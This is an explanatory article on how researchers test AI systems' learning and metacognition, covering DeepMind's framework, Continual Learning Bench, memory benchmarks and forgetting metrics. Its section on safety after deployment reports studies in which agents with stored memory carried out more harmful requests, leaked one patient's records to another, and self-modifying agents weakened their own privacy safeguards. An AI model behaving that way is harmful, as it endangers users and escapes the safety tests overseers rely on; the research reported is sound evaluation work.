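# Testing how AI systems learn and monitor their own thinking, and why good tests are still scarce

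## What do learning and metacognition mean for an AI system, and who says the tests are missing?

Learning is acquiring new knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. Psychologists have long studied both in people. Researchers now also try to measure them in AI systems, especially those that run on large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT.

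Suppose an AI office assistant reads prices as dollars when the company's database stores them in cents. A user corrects it on Monday, but it makes the same mistake on Friday. It has failed to learn. Now suppose a second assistant answers a hundred questions, gets eighty right, and rates itself 95 per cent sure of every answer. Its failure is metacognitive, because its confidence doesn't help the user identify the twenty wrong answers.

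A high exam score reveals neither fault. An exam that asks each question once, with no connection between questions, can't test whether an assistant learns from earlier ones. The second assistant scores 80, the same as one that was sure of its 80 right answers and doubtful about the other 20. Cacioli (2026) argues in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* that a model with fewer right answers is often more useful, provided that it flags its errors accurately. A user has to look up only 25 answers from an assistant that gets 75 right and flags its 25 errors, but all 100 from one that gets 80 right and flags nothing.

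Both faults occur in real systems. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems forty questions in a row about an unfamiliar database, which does store some of its prices in cents. The systems commonly held on to wrong early conclusions, even after feedback that their answers were incorrect. Cacioli, an independent researcher, had twenty models decide after most of their answers whether to keep or withdraw them. Five of the models kept nearly everything and withdrew wrong answers about as rarely as right ones. The exact rates are rough, because each model took the test only once and the most accurate models made few errors to withdraw.

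### Where a language model can learn

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. It calculates these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. Developers run the model over vast quantities of text, compare its predictions with the token that came next, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. They then train it further on sample conversations and with rewards for good answers. After that, they normally leave the weights alone, so the model uses the same weights to answer a question on Friday as it did on Monday.

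Developers could add Monday's correction to the model's weights by running another round of training that includes it. The change would last, but training is slow and expensive, and an ordinary user cannot order it. Far more often, the correction goes into the context, which is all the text available to the model when it answers, including its instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. When something in the context helps a model do better while its weights stay unchanged, researchers call this in-context learning. It lasts only as long as the text stays in the context, and a new conversation starts with an empty one.

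The software around the model can get round that by saving notes to a file and putting them back into the context days later. Asawa and colleagues tested several such arrangements. In the simplest, the model keeps the entire conversation in its context for as long as it fits. In another, the model keeps a notepad that it updates every turn and rereads on the next. A third uses Mem0, a memory tool that extracts memories automatically and fetches the ten most relevant for each new step. The notes reach the model only through its context, so this is still in-context learning, but the system as a whole can now retain information for days.

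A model's harness is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, are harnesses, and both automatically compress a conversation once it grows long. The model can no longer use whatever the compression drops. The harness's role in memory makes the assistant's failure on Friday hard to diagnose, because several different faults would show the user the same wrong price. The model may have used the correction for the rest of Monday's conversation, then begun Friday with an empty context because its harness didn't save notes. The harness may instead have saved the note but failed to fetch it, or the note may have been in the context and the model failed to use it.

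A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most work like the exam above. Asawa and colleagues point out that designers of standard benchmarks choose diverse items that are independent of one another, so a sufficiently capable model can do well without learning anything during the test.

### How DeepMind divides the two abilities

The definitions of learning and metacognition here come from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues. Google DeepMind published the paper in March 2026 as a framework for judging how far AI systems are from artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory,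 reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on the others.

The framework concerns what a system can accomplish and leaves open how. On this view, a line in a notes file counts as learning as much as a changed weight does, if it improves the system's performance.

Burnell and colleagues list six kinds of learning. Concept formation means abstracting the key features of things into a category. For example, an assistant might work out from a few dozen support tickets what a particular firm treats as urgent. Associative learning picks up relationships between things that appear together, such as a certain error message and the nightly backup. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards and punishments that follow an action, while observational learning relies on watching somebody else perform the task. Procedural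 learning means acquiring a skill through practice. Language learning covers new vocabulary and syntax, and Burnell and colleagues also include programming languages and the conventions for using software tools.

A system could be good at some of these kinds of learning and poor at others. In people, according to the paper, procedural learning can work independently of learning facts. A test of whether a system remembers corrections therefore covers only a small part of learning, and a high score would be weak evidence that the system is good at, for instance, observational learning.

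They define learning as acquiring knowledge and memory as keeping it. A system fails at learning if it can recall what it had already stored but doesn't update it, and at memory if it takes in new information but later loses it. They concede that the two may be difficult to separate in an evaluation. With the assistant that gave the wrong price, a tester would have to check on Monday afternoon whether it had learned the correction to tell whether Friday's error was a failure of learning or memory.

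According to a footnote in the framework, many current systems learn only during training or in context, and truly robust and adaptive behaviour would require them to learn and retain new things over time. Stored notes are hard to classify because they outlast the conversation but work only when they are put back into the context. The framework doesn't specify a mechanism for retention, so notes probably count if they let a system use what it learned earlier, and testing is needed to show whether they do.

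The framework divides metacognition into three parts. Metacognitive knowledge is what a system knows about its own abilities, limits, learning processes and habits. The framework leaves open the possibility that this is only a special case of knowledge about the world. The two can be hard to separate, since a model may have learned from its training text that language models miscount letters, and can repeat this without inspecting itself. Metacognitive monitoring is judging one's own processes as they run. It includes estimating how likely an answer is to be right (confidence calibration), noticing errors, judging how well one has learned something, and identifying where information came from. Metacognitive control is using this knowledge and monitoring to change course, for example by correcting an error or switching to a better way of studying.

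The assistant that is 95 per cent sure of everything fails at monitoring. If it had rated its twenty wrong answers as doubtful but still delivered them without a warning or a second check, its monitoring would have been sound and its control faulty. Cacioli builds on the same distinction, from a 1990 framework by the psychologists Nelson and Narens, and stresses that monitoring and control can each occur without the other. For example, a system that withdraws every answer, right or wrong, exercises a sort of control without monitoring.

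Learning and metacognition also overlap. A student who stops revising the chapters she already knows is monitoring and controlling her learning, and Burnell and colleagues place both abilities under metacognition. Similarly, an AI system that cannot tell which of its conclusions are shaky has little basis for deciding what to relearn.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Yale University and the University of California, Irvine, finds no consensus on what metacognition means for a language model, so two tests of "metacognition" could have hardly anything in common. Much of the literature applies the term to any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it, which fits the psychological concept only loosely. One definition in the survey is the ability to evaluate competence from internal representations. Another concerns a model's belief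 that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A third, called "meta-reflection", concerns maintaining performance by changing strategy when the constraints of a task change.

Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a bare model would not behave like the product that people use. They acknowledge that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also invalidate a test. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory for history. They offer no general solution and leave the problem to the designers of each test.

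### The claim that the tests are missing

Burnell and colleagues find useful benchmarks for three of their ten faculties (problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world) and "large coverage gaps" in four others (metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition). Many of the good benchmarks are also fully public, so a model may have been trained on the questions. Burnell and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks are not sufficient to evaluate AI cognition reliably. A day after the paper's date, Burnell and Kelly (2026) listed the same four faculties, plus executive functions, as the five with the largest evaluation gap and announced a public competition to design tests for them in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post on Google's blog.

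The paper is thin evidence that good tests are missing, because it asserts the gap in one sentence and includes no count or review of the tests it calls inadequate. Its publisher was also about to pay people to fill the gap. The claim is only the judgment of well-placed experts, though it carries more weight because others reached similar views separately.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had made much the same complaint in its *AI Capability Indicators* of June 2025. In the chapter on metacognition, it found that existing evaluations often confuse the difficulty of a task with the metacognition it demands, and that poorly refined benchmarks hindered accurate assessment. For learning, the OECD's experts rated AI systems by analysing what kinds of learning their design made possible, and described quantitative measures as something researchers could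 still develop. The ratings are now out of date, since those for metacognition are based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the OECD's complaint was about the tests.

Two of the statements from 2026 deserve some skepticism because they came from researchers introducing their own tests, who had a reason to describe the field as empty. Cacioli wrote in April that no standardised tool existed for measuring whether a language model can monitor the correctness of its own answers. Asawa and colleagues wrote in June that no high-quality benchmark existed for continual learning, the ability to improve over a sequence of tasks. Both papers do acknowledge earlier attempts. Cacioli cites experiments on models' self-knowledge from as early as 2022, and Asawa and colleagues discuss half a dozen earlier benchmarks and explain why each falls short.

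The July survey by Liu and colleagues is better evidence because it reviews the field and does not launch a benchmark. It describes several existing tests of metacognition, including MetaMedQA, a set of medical questions that includes invented diseases and malformed items to test whether a model recognises what it cannot answer. Liu and colleagues still consider metacognition under-represented among benchmarks and hard to measure reliably. The dispute is therefore over the quality of the existing tests, which are tied to particular settings, measure disconnected skills, and produce scores that are influenced by a model's general ability.

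A mature test, as the word is used here, is one whose results a reader could rely on without taking the designers' word for them. There must be evidence that it measures the ability it is named after, which psychologists call construct validity. Its scores must be repeatable, which is hard to achieve with language models because the same system can give very different results on a second run. It needs controls that rule out other explanations of a good score, such as prior knowledge of the answers. It also needs a baseline for comparison, perhaps the same system without its earlier experience, or a sample of people who did the same tasks. Finally, someone other than the designers must have checked the work. Burnell and colleagues ask for much of this in their proposal, including the human comparison.

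DeepMind made its claim in March 2026, and Burnell and colleagues left it unchanged in the copy of the paper they posted in May. Cacioli's battery appeared between those dates, and Continual Learning Bench followed in June. New tests like these could make the claim out of date, but publication alone doesn't make a test mature. For example, Cacioli ran the battery only once per model, which can't show whether the results are repeatable, and lists testing this as future work.

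## Why do ordinary benchmarks and memory tests not measure learning?

In an ordinary benchmark run, a model with fixed weights answers each question in an empty context, and its score is the average of its marks. Because the model starts every question from the same state, question 100 would get the same mark if it came first, apart from random variation in the model's answers. Learning would show up as a difference between earlier and later performance, and this design rules that difference out.

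*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers had a good reason to want independent items. Researchers wanted to know how a model would do on data it had not seen, so they drew the training and test examples at random from the same source. Patterns that held in training would then hold in the test, and the test score was a fair estimate of performance on further data of that kind.

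That older design did provide some evidence about learning, because researchers trained each new model from scratch on the same examples. A higher test score meant that one method had learned more than another from the same data. Commercial language models arrive already trained, on text that their developers chose and seldom disclose in full. Testers no longer control the training, so the score describes only the finished model. Sculley and colleagues, who did the work at the competition host Kaggle, want a steady supply of new tasks because a model may have seen the old ones. New tasks would make memorised answers less useful, but a task that the model attempts only once can't show improvement.

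A sequence of questions can test learning only if the earlier ones reveal something that the model didn't know and that the later ones require. The questions in Continual Learning Bench meet this condition because they all concern the same unfamiliar database. Unrelated questions from existing benchmarks don't meet it, even if a tester asks them one after another without clearing the context. A chemistry problem, for example, contains nothing that helps with a question about Roman law or a bug in a Python program, so even a perfect learner could pick up little more than the preferred answer format. A model that would get 80 per cent of such questions right without learning will beat one that would get 70 per cent, even if the second model is the better learner.

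### Tests of long conversations

Memory tests look more promising because they give a system something to carry forward. Researchers often use LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations from 2024. According to *Hippocampus* (2026), a paper on memory software, pairs of AI agents with invented personalities and life events chatted over many sessions, and people then edited the dialogues for consistency. *AMA* (2026), a paper on another memory system, reports that the conversations average 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens, and it uses 1,540 questions about them. More than half of the questions (841) are "single-hop", which *RecMem* (2026) defines as asking for a specific fact from a single past session. The others combine several sessions, concern dates and sequence, or also need outside knowledge.

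*EffGen* (2026), a paper on agents that run on small models, gives an example of this kind of item. At turn 15 of a conversation about travel, someone proposes booking a hotel in Prague for 12 to 15 June. At turn 47, the system has to state which hotel dates they discussed. It passes if it finds the earlier line and repeats the dates.

Taking in a new fact is a simple kind of learning, so the item has some relevance. But the system is no better at booking hotels after the question than before it. A current model can also fit all 16,600 tokens in its context and pass by reading them, without any memory software. To test for a skill, the tester would have to let the assistant book several trips, have the traveller reject hotels far from a station, and see whether the assistant makes a better first choice in Vienna.

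LongMemEval, also from 2024, is harder. It pairs each question with a chat history of about 115,000 tokens, modeled on "needle in a haystack" tests, which hide one fact in a long text. Some questions concern facts that the user later changed, and others test whether the system declines to answer when it should. But the system still answers only after the final session, from a record someone else completed, and doesn't attempt a task, see the result and try again.

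*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests as essentially reading comprehension with long inputs and short answers. It separates declarative memory, which holds facts, from procedural memory, which holds knowledge of how to do a task, including what went well or badly before. Its own benchmark draws on eleven existing datasets of dialogue, legal, academic and writing tasks, including LoCoMo. A language model plays the user and comments on answers to four fifths of the tasks. The system under test receives those comments and is scored on the remaining fifth.

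Ai and colleagues tested three specialised memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS) against plain search over the same material. The memory systems beat a simple keyword search on the LoCoMo questions, but none of them consistently beat plain search across the whole benchmark. The researchers suggest that developers had tailored the systems to long inputs with short answers, and that the systems store comments on past work the same way they store facts.

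This is good evidence that a high LoCoMo score doesn't predict learning from feedback, but weaker evidence about what the best current systems can learn, because the main runs used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the feedback was simulated. That feedback was also on answers the bare model had given earlier, so the memory systems were learning from another system's mistakes.

### A ranking of the evidence

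*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) ranks memory tests by the conclusions their results can support. It puts LoCoMo and LongMemEval among the tests that supply a finished history and then ask about it, where a good score shows that the system can remember and use information. MemoryAgentBench is more informative because the system has to keep writing to its memory as material arrives, and some of the facts change along the way. A good score there shows that the system's stored state accumulates and can change. Tests come closest to measuring continual learning when they show that feedback on earlier tasks improves later behaviour, compared with a matched system that lacks the experience. Examples are LifelongAgentBench and AgentCL, which set sequences of interactive tasks with feedback.

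The ranking reflects the several ways a stored experience can fail to help. The record has to survive in storage, reach the context when it matters, influence the decision, and improve the result. An assistant might save a note that the traveller wants to be near a station, retrieve it for the Vienna trip, and still propose a hotel in the suburbs. The assistant would still get full marks for the note on a recall test. Improving one step can also make another worse. For example, a larger store keeps more notes, but the useful one may then be missed during retrieval because there are more to choose from.

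The framework also gives more weight to feedback from outside the system, such as a user's correction, than to the system's own reflections. A system can store a mistaken reflection and later retrieve it as fact.

The ranking is based on reasoning, and no experiment has yet shown that the tests it places highest better predict how systems improve in use. The MemoryBench results fit the ranking, since the memory systems' advantage on a fixed history didn't carry over to learning from feedback. MemoryBench itself is hard to place in the ranking because it has feedback and separate test items, but in its main runs the system doesn't learn from the consequences of its own actions.

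### Retention, forgetting and transfer

Machine-learning researchers were measuring learning over a sequence of tasks long before chat assistants. They trained small neural networks on one task after another and looked for catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys the ability to do an old one. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) used twenty tasks in recognising handwritten digits, with the digits rotated differently in each task. An ordinary network trained on the tasks in order, with five passes over each, had an average accuracy of 43 per cent at the end. Its accuracy reached 89 per cent when the examples from all the tasks were shuffled together.

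To measure such effects, they tested the network on every task after each stage of training. Write R(i, j) for the accuracy on task j after training on task i, T for the number of tasks, and b(j) for the accuracy on task j of an untrained network with random weights. Their three measures are:

- Average accuracy = 1/T × the sum of R(T, i), for i from 1 to T
- Backward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × the sum of [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], for i from 1 to T − 1
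- Forward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × the sum of [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)], for i from 2 to T

Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks, and a large negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is the head start that earlier training gives on a task the network hasn't yet trained on. Here is an invented example with three tasks, in percentages:

| Stage at which the network takes the tests | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
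|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After training on task 1 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| After training on task 2 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| After training on task 3 | 70 | 75 | 90 |

The final average is (70 + 75 + 90) / 3, or about 78. Backward transfer is [(70 − 80) + (75 − 80)] / 2 = −7.5 points, and forward transfer is [(60 − 50) + (60 − 50)] / 2 = 10 points. The average alone does not show the forgetting or the head start.

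Backward transfer misses part of the drop in accuracy on task 1, which rose to 90 and then fell to 70. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore define forgetting as the best earlier accuracy on a task minus the current accuracy. In the example, forgetting is 90 − 70 = 20 points for task 1 and 80 − 75 = 5 for task 2, an average of 12.5. They also measure "intransigence", the inability to learn a new task k, by training a reference model on the data from all tasks so far and subtracting R(k, k) from its accuracy on task k. A network that doesn't change when trained on new tasks forgets nothing but scores badly on intransigence.

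Researchers sometimes define these terms differently. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines forward transfer by comparing R(i, i) with the accuracy of a separate model trained on task i alone. If such models reached 85 per cent on both task 2 and task 3, forward transfer in the example would be [(80 − 85) + (90 − 85)] / 2 = 0 points instead of 10.

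These measures fit commercial language models poorly. A tester needs to control the training and examine the model after each stage, but companies release finished models and outsiders can't see the earlier stages. There is also no untrained baseline, because a language model's training text usually includes something like each task. A good score on task 2 before any practice may therefore have nothing to do with task 1. Measuring intransigence would require training a second large model on all the data as a reference, though Chaudhry and colleagues allow an approximation when this is too expensive.

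When a system learns through stored notes, however, a tester can build a similar table without touching the weights by saving copies of the memory and running the same tests on each. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes this, along with a measure of retention suited to such systems. The tester measures the gain from experience immediately and again after a delay and some unrelated work, then divides the second gain by the first. If experience raises the score by 20 points at first and by 15 points a week later, the system has retained three quarters of its gain. If the first gain is zero, the system failed to learn and had nothing to retain.

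### When a system changes after its safety test

A safety test also usually starts from a clean state, and its result describes the system with the memory it had that day. For a fixed model without a memory, that description stays accurate until the developer changes something. An assistant that collects notes will have different text in its context after six months, and may behave differently even though its weights are the same. Several experiments measured this effect in 2026.

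In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let AI agents store experience from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful requests. On BrowserART, a safety benchmark for agents that use a web browser, Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out 17 per cent of the requests without stored experience and 23 per cent with it. GPT-4o went from 37 to 50 per cent. The rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. To test whether longer inputs caused the rise, Zhao and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment, in which they replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. Claude then carried out 17 per cent of the requests and GPT-4o 38 per cent, compared with 22 and 51 per cent with the experience. They attribute the rise to the stored experience describing how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. The models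 date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

An increase in unsafe behaviour over months of use wouldn't prove that memory caused it. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant through 1,867 real messages from Enron as the company headed for collapse. Violations increased both with and without memory as the messages grew more sensitive. For their main experiment, they therefore copied the assistant's memory after every 200 interactions and tested the assistant with each copy on the same 40 harmless requests, without letting it store anything from the test. They also ran each request without memory. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content came from the memory. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might answer one diabetic patient with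 details from another's records.

In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the violation rate reached roughly 30 to 50 per cent for memory designs that search widely through the past. For a design that favours recent exchanges, it mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these figures do not estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The measure also ignores cases where memory made an unsafe answer safe, so the net harm may be smaller. Agents that work directly on a user's computer and keep notes in files showed a similar rise, including agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. That experiment had only twenty requests, so a rate of 10 per cent means two failures.

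Some agents can rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared such agents with frozen copies that couldn't change themselves. One agent wrote itself a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. The benchmark's procedure for finding tests generated 3,435 candidate safety tests, of which the changed agents failed 32 per cent and the frozen copies 24 per cent. The real gap may be smaller, because the procedure revised candidates in search of failures by the changed agents. In the 720 final tests, the changed agents failed 43.9 per cent on safety and the frozen copies failed none, but the procedure favoured tests that a frozen copy passed and a changed agent failed. The changed agents also completed more of their tasks in the final tests, 47.2 per cent against 35.7. A test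 of learning that counted only completed tasks would have recorded an improvement and missed the safety failures.

A developer could repeat a safety test as an agent's memory grows, but choosing when to repeat it is difficult. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that a specific incident in an agent's experience can change its behaviour abruptly, which could happen between two scheduled tests. The October 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* also notes that different benchmarks reveal different parts of such a change. For instance, one shows how an agent handles attacks that reach it through its tools, and another shows whether it recognises risks. An agent could therefore pass one test again after becoming less safe in a way that only the other would detect.

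## How can learning be separated from what a system could already do?

If a system correctly answers the fortieth question in a sequence, it may have learned from the first thirty-nine, or it may have been able to answer from the start. A tester can find out by giving it the question both with and without its earlier experience and comparing the scores. Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026, relies on this comparison. It also has rules for choosing tasks in which earlier questions help with later ones.

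### Tasks in which experience should help

A task in the benchmark is a whole sequence of problems, and each problem is an instance. Asawa and colleagues admit a task only if it meets three criteria:

- **Headroom.** Every system should start well below the maximum score. The thing to be learned must therefore be specific to the task, because a stronger model could otherwise do well using what it knew from training.
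- **Shared hidden structure.** The instances must have something in common that nobody tells the system but that it can work out, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of a poker opponent.
- **Informative feedback.** Earlier instances must produce evidence that helps with later ones, for example error messages or failed tests.

In an August 2026 talk, Asawa explained headroom with an example. If GPT-5 and GPT-6 learn in the same way, the newer model shouldn't score higher on the benchmark just because it is more capable.

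Two members of the team check each proposed task against the criteria. Two or three experts in the field then review its specification, judging whether the work is realistic, whether knowledge from early steps is useful later, and whether any improvement would be large enough to measure. Experts spent an average of a little over two hours on each round of review. Their approval is evidence that a task is learnable, but weaker evidence than seeing a person or program improve at it.

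The first release has six tasks with 301 instances in total:

| Task | Instances | What there is to learn | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | Overlap between the reported and the true channels |
| Codebase adaptation | 19 bug fixes | Where the code and tests are in two software projects | Fixing each bug in few steps |
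| Cohort studies | 20 patient datasets | What determines survival in an invented disease | Survival estimates that beat a flat guess |
| Database exploration | 40 questions | How an unfamiliar database stores its data | Correct answers after few queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed strategies of three types of opponent | Profit per hand |
| Sales prediction | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and price effects across three shops | Accurate five-year forecasts |

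### Forty questions about one database

The database task uses real Amazon product data and reviews for 50,000 products in each of three categories: office products, electronics and musical instruments. An expert wrote the forty questions by hand. For each question, the system may run up to 15 exploratory queries in SQL, the standard database language, before answering.

Nobody tells the system how the database is organised, and Asawa and colleagues made the organisation hard to guess. They abbreviated the column names, using "prc" for price, for example. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while the other two categories use dollars. Electronics also lacks a table that the other categories have, so a query that works for guitars may fail for headphones. They also added misleading columns, including an out-of-date average rating that exists for only 30 per cent of office products.

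Question 8 requires a count of verified purchases in electronics. A system that has learned from the first seven questions can do this with one query, because it has already worked out which table holds the electronics reviews and that the "vrf" column marks verified purchases with a 1. A system that starts afresh needs two or three queries, because it has to find the table and the column first. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores 1 minus the share of the 15 queries used, so a correct answer scores 0.93 after one query and 0.80 after three.

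After question 20, the database goes through a migration, a reorganisation like those companies carry out when they update their software. The electronics data gets a new column with updated prices but keeps the old one, so a query that uses the old column still runs but returns an outdated price. The musical instrument reviews get separate columns for year and month, and 30 per cent of the original dates disappear. One table gets the suffix "_legacy" and loses some rows, while a new table takes over its role.

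Researchers call such a change concept drift. Part of what the system has learned is now false but the rest is still true, so a system does badly if it either trusts all its old knowledge or discards all of it. The paper presents noticing the migration as part of the challenge, but Asawa said in his talk that the testers tell the system about it. The task therefore measures whether a system can work out which of its beliefs are out of date, but gives little evidence of whether it would notice an unannounced change.

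### Gain and normalised gain

In a stateful run, the system keeps its experience from one instance to the next. In a stateless run, the testers reset it before every instance. Gain is the difference between the two rewards on the same instance:

Gain = stateful reward − stateless reward

A hard question lowers both rewards, so most of its difficulty cancels out. The system's initial ability should cancel out in the same way.

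The poker results show why total reward isn't enough to measure learning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets, the unit of profit here) over 120 hands when the testers reset it before each hand. GPT-5.4, which kept its full history with the same opponents, won 96. Sonnet won more than three times as much with no memory of earlier hands because it played better poker to begin with.

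The headroom criterion works much better in spectrum monitoring than in poker. A system's stateless score is its reward minus its gain, and in spectrum monitoring all twelve systems score 19.8 out of a possible 90. Without earlier scans, a system can report only the transmitters that are active now, so a more capable model has no advantage. In poker, the stateless scores range from 37 to 317.

To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

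Normalised gain = (mean stateful reward − mean stateless reward) / (maximum reward − mean stateless reward)

Suppose a system uses 12 of its 15 queries without experience and 3 with it, and answers correctly both times. Its rewards are 0.2 and 0.8. If the maximum reward is 1, its normalised gain is (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75, so experience closed three quarters of the gap between its initial reward and the maximum. Physics teachers have used the same formula since the 1990s to compare classes that start a course with different levels of knowledge.

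Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.21 per database question without experience and 0.55 with it, a normalised gain of 44 per cent. That was the best result on this task.

Normalised reward uses a similar formula but replaces the system's own stateless score with GPT-5.4's. A system gets a positive score if it does better after all its experience than GPT-5.4 did without any. Because every system is compared with the same baseline, normalised reward also reflects how capable the system was at the start.

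### What the systems gained

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and harness and averaged five runs per task, except for Codex, which they mostly ran once because of its cost. The table shows normalised gain for four of the systems, calculated from the published totals for each task. ACE is a memory system that keeps a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after every instance.

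| | Sonnet 4.6, full history | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales prediction | 71% | 65% | 75% | 13% |
| Database exploration | 25% | 44% | 11% | 7% |
| Spectrum monitoring | 24% | 35% | 23% | 0% |
| Codebase adaptation | 23% | 6% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohort studies | 7% | −13% | 16% | 13% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% | 0% |
| **Average normalised gain** | 25.4% | 23.9% | 18.2% | 8.6% |
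| **Normalised reward** | 22.3% | 19.0% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| **Cost of one run of all six tasks** | $30.40 | $38.60 | $31.50 | $62.80 |

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context came first on both measures. It gained more than Claude Code, but the difference is well within the margin of error, and the two were tied at 24.1 per cent on Asawa and colleagues' online leaderboard in late November 2026. ACE cost more than any other system and gained about a third as much as the leader.

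The paper concludes that simply keeping everything in the context beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 on GPT-5.4 gained almost exactly as much as GPT-5.4 with its full history (20.2 and 20.1 per cent). The result may also depend on the length of the tasks, which have at most 120 instances, so a long context can hold much of what happened. Asawa suggested that this method might do worse over hundreds or thousands of instances.

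Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Almost half of the leader's total comes from sales prediction. In poker, keeping notes hurt Sonnet's results badly. It won only 115 big blinds when it kept them, compared with 317 when the testers erased them before each hand.

Hardly any system learned much from the cohort studies, although experts had judged the task learnable. Asawa and colleagues think misleading correlations in the data caused the poor results. It is also doubtful that the task meets their third criterion, because the system gets no feedback on how good its estimates were and can learn only by comparing datasets.

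This task is also why the notepad had a respectable gain but a normalised reward of only 3.5 per cent. Its normalised reward was −79 per cent on the cohort studies and averaged 20 per cent over the other five tasks. The November leaderboard listed the notepad at 13.2 per cent, and several other averages had moved too, so small differences in rank mean little. The leaderboard still had the original twelve systems, none running on models released after the paper.

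### Old knowledge and new conditions

A system might gain by adapting quickly after each change, or by carrying over what it knew before. Asawa and colleagues separate the two by dividing every task into stages, such as the database before and after its migration. They count the gain on the first instance of each stage as stability, because the system has only old experience at that point, and the gain on the remaining instances as plasticity. Weighted by their shares of the instances, the two add up to the normalised gain.

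Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well to new information. Full-history systems and Claude Code gained mostly through plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, which suggests that they had to relearn after each change. These results rest on few instances. In the database task, only questions 1 and 21 count towards stability, and no system has any experience at question 1, so only question 21 measures the effect of old knowledge after the migration in each run.

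Splitting the score is still better than reporting one total. Wang, Li and Shen (2026) argue that aggregate scores for memory systems hide forgetting and negative transfer, in which earlier experience makes a system worse at later tasks. A system could gain a lot before the migration, lose some of that gain afterwards and still finish with a positive total.

Two transcripts in the paper show how such failures happen. In sales prediction, an agent decided it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. The next year it decided it had forecast too few and predicted 321 sales, rising to 580 four years later. Asawa and colleagues say that recent observations overwhelmed the agent's longer view of demand.

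The other transcript comes from the cohort studies. At the fifteenth dataset, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which it couldn't identify from the current data. It had seen the relevant variables in earlier datasets, but dismissed these groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same three survival figures. It scored 0.005, about as much as a flat guess. The paper classes this as a failure of plasticity, but it looks at least as much like a failure of stability, the paper's term for reusing old knowledge. The two are therefore harder to distinguish in practice than in the formula.

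### When the baseline or the maximum is wrong

A system that starts with a lower score has more room to improve. On the database task, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.6 both reached about 15.0 points out of 40 with their full histories, but Flash gained more because it started from 3.5 and Sonnet from 6.5. Dividing each gain by the points the system had left to gain reduces Flash's advantage, to 32 per cent against 25, but doesn't remove it. Whenever two systems finish level below the maximum, this formula gives the higher score to the one that started lower.

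Flash may have learned more about the database. It may also have spent some of its early questions picking up habits that Sonnet already had, such as checking a column's format before using it. Gain doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Asawa accepts that a weak system can look good on this measure, so he wants gain, reward and cost considered together.

A harness can also lower its own baseline. Without experience, Sonnet scored 0.58 on the cohort studies in the full-history harness and −1.58 in the notepad harness. With the notepad, it had the highest gain of all twelve systems but the lowest reward. A designer who cared only about gain could build a harness that works badly when its memory is empty. Comparing every memory system with the best memoryless version of the same model would remove that incentive.

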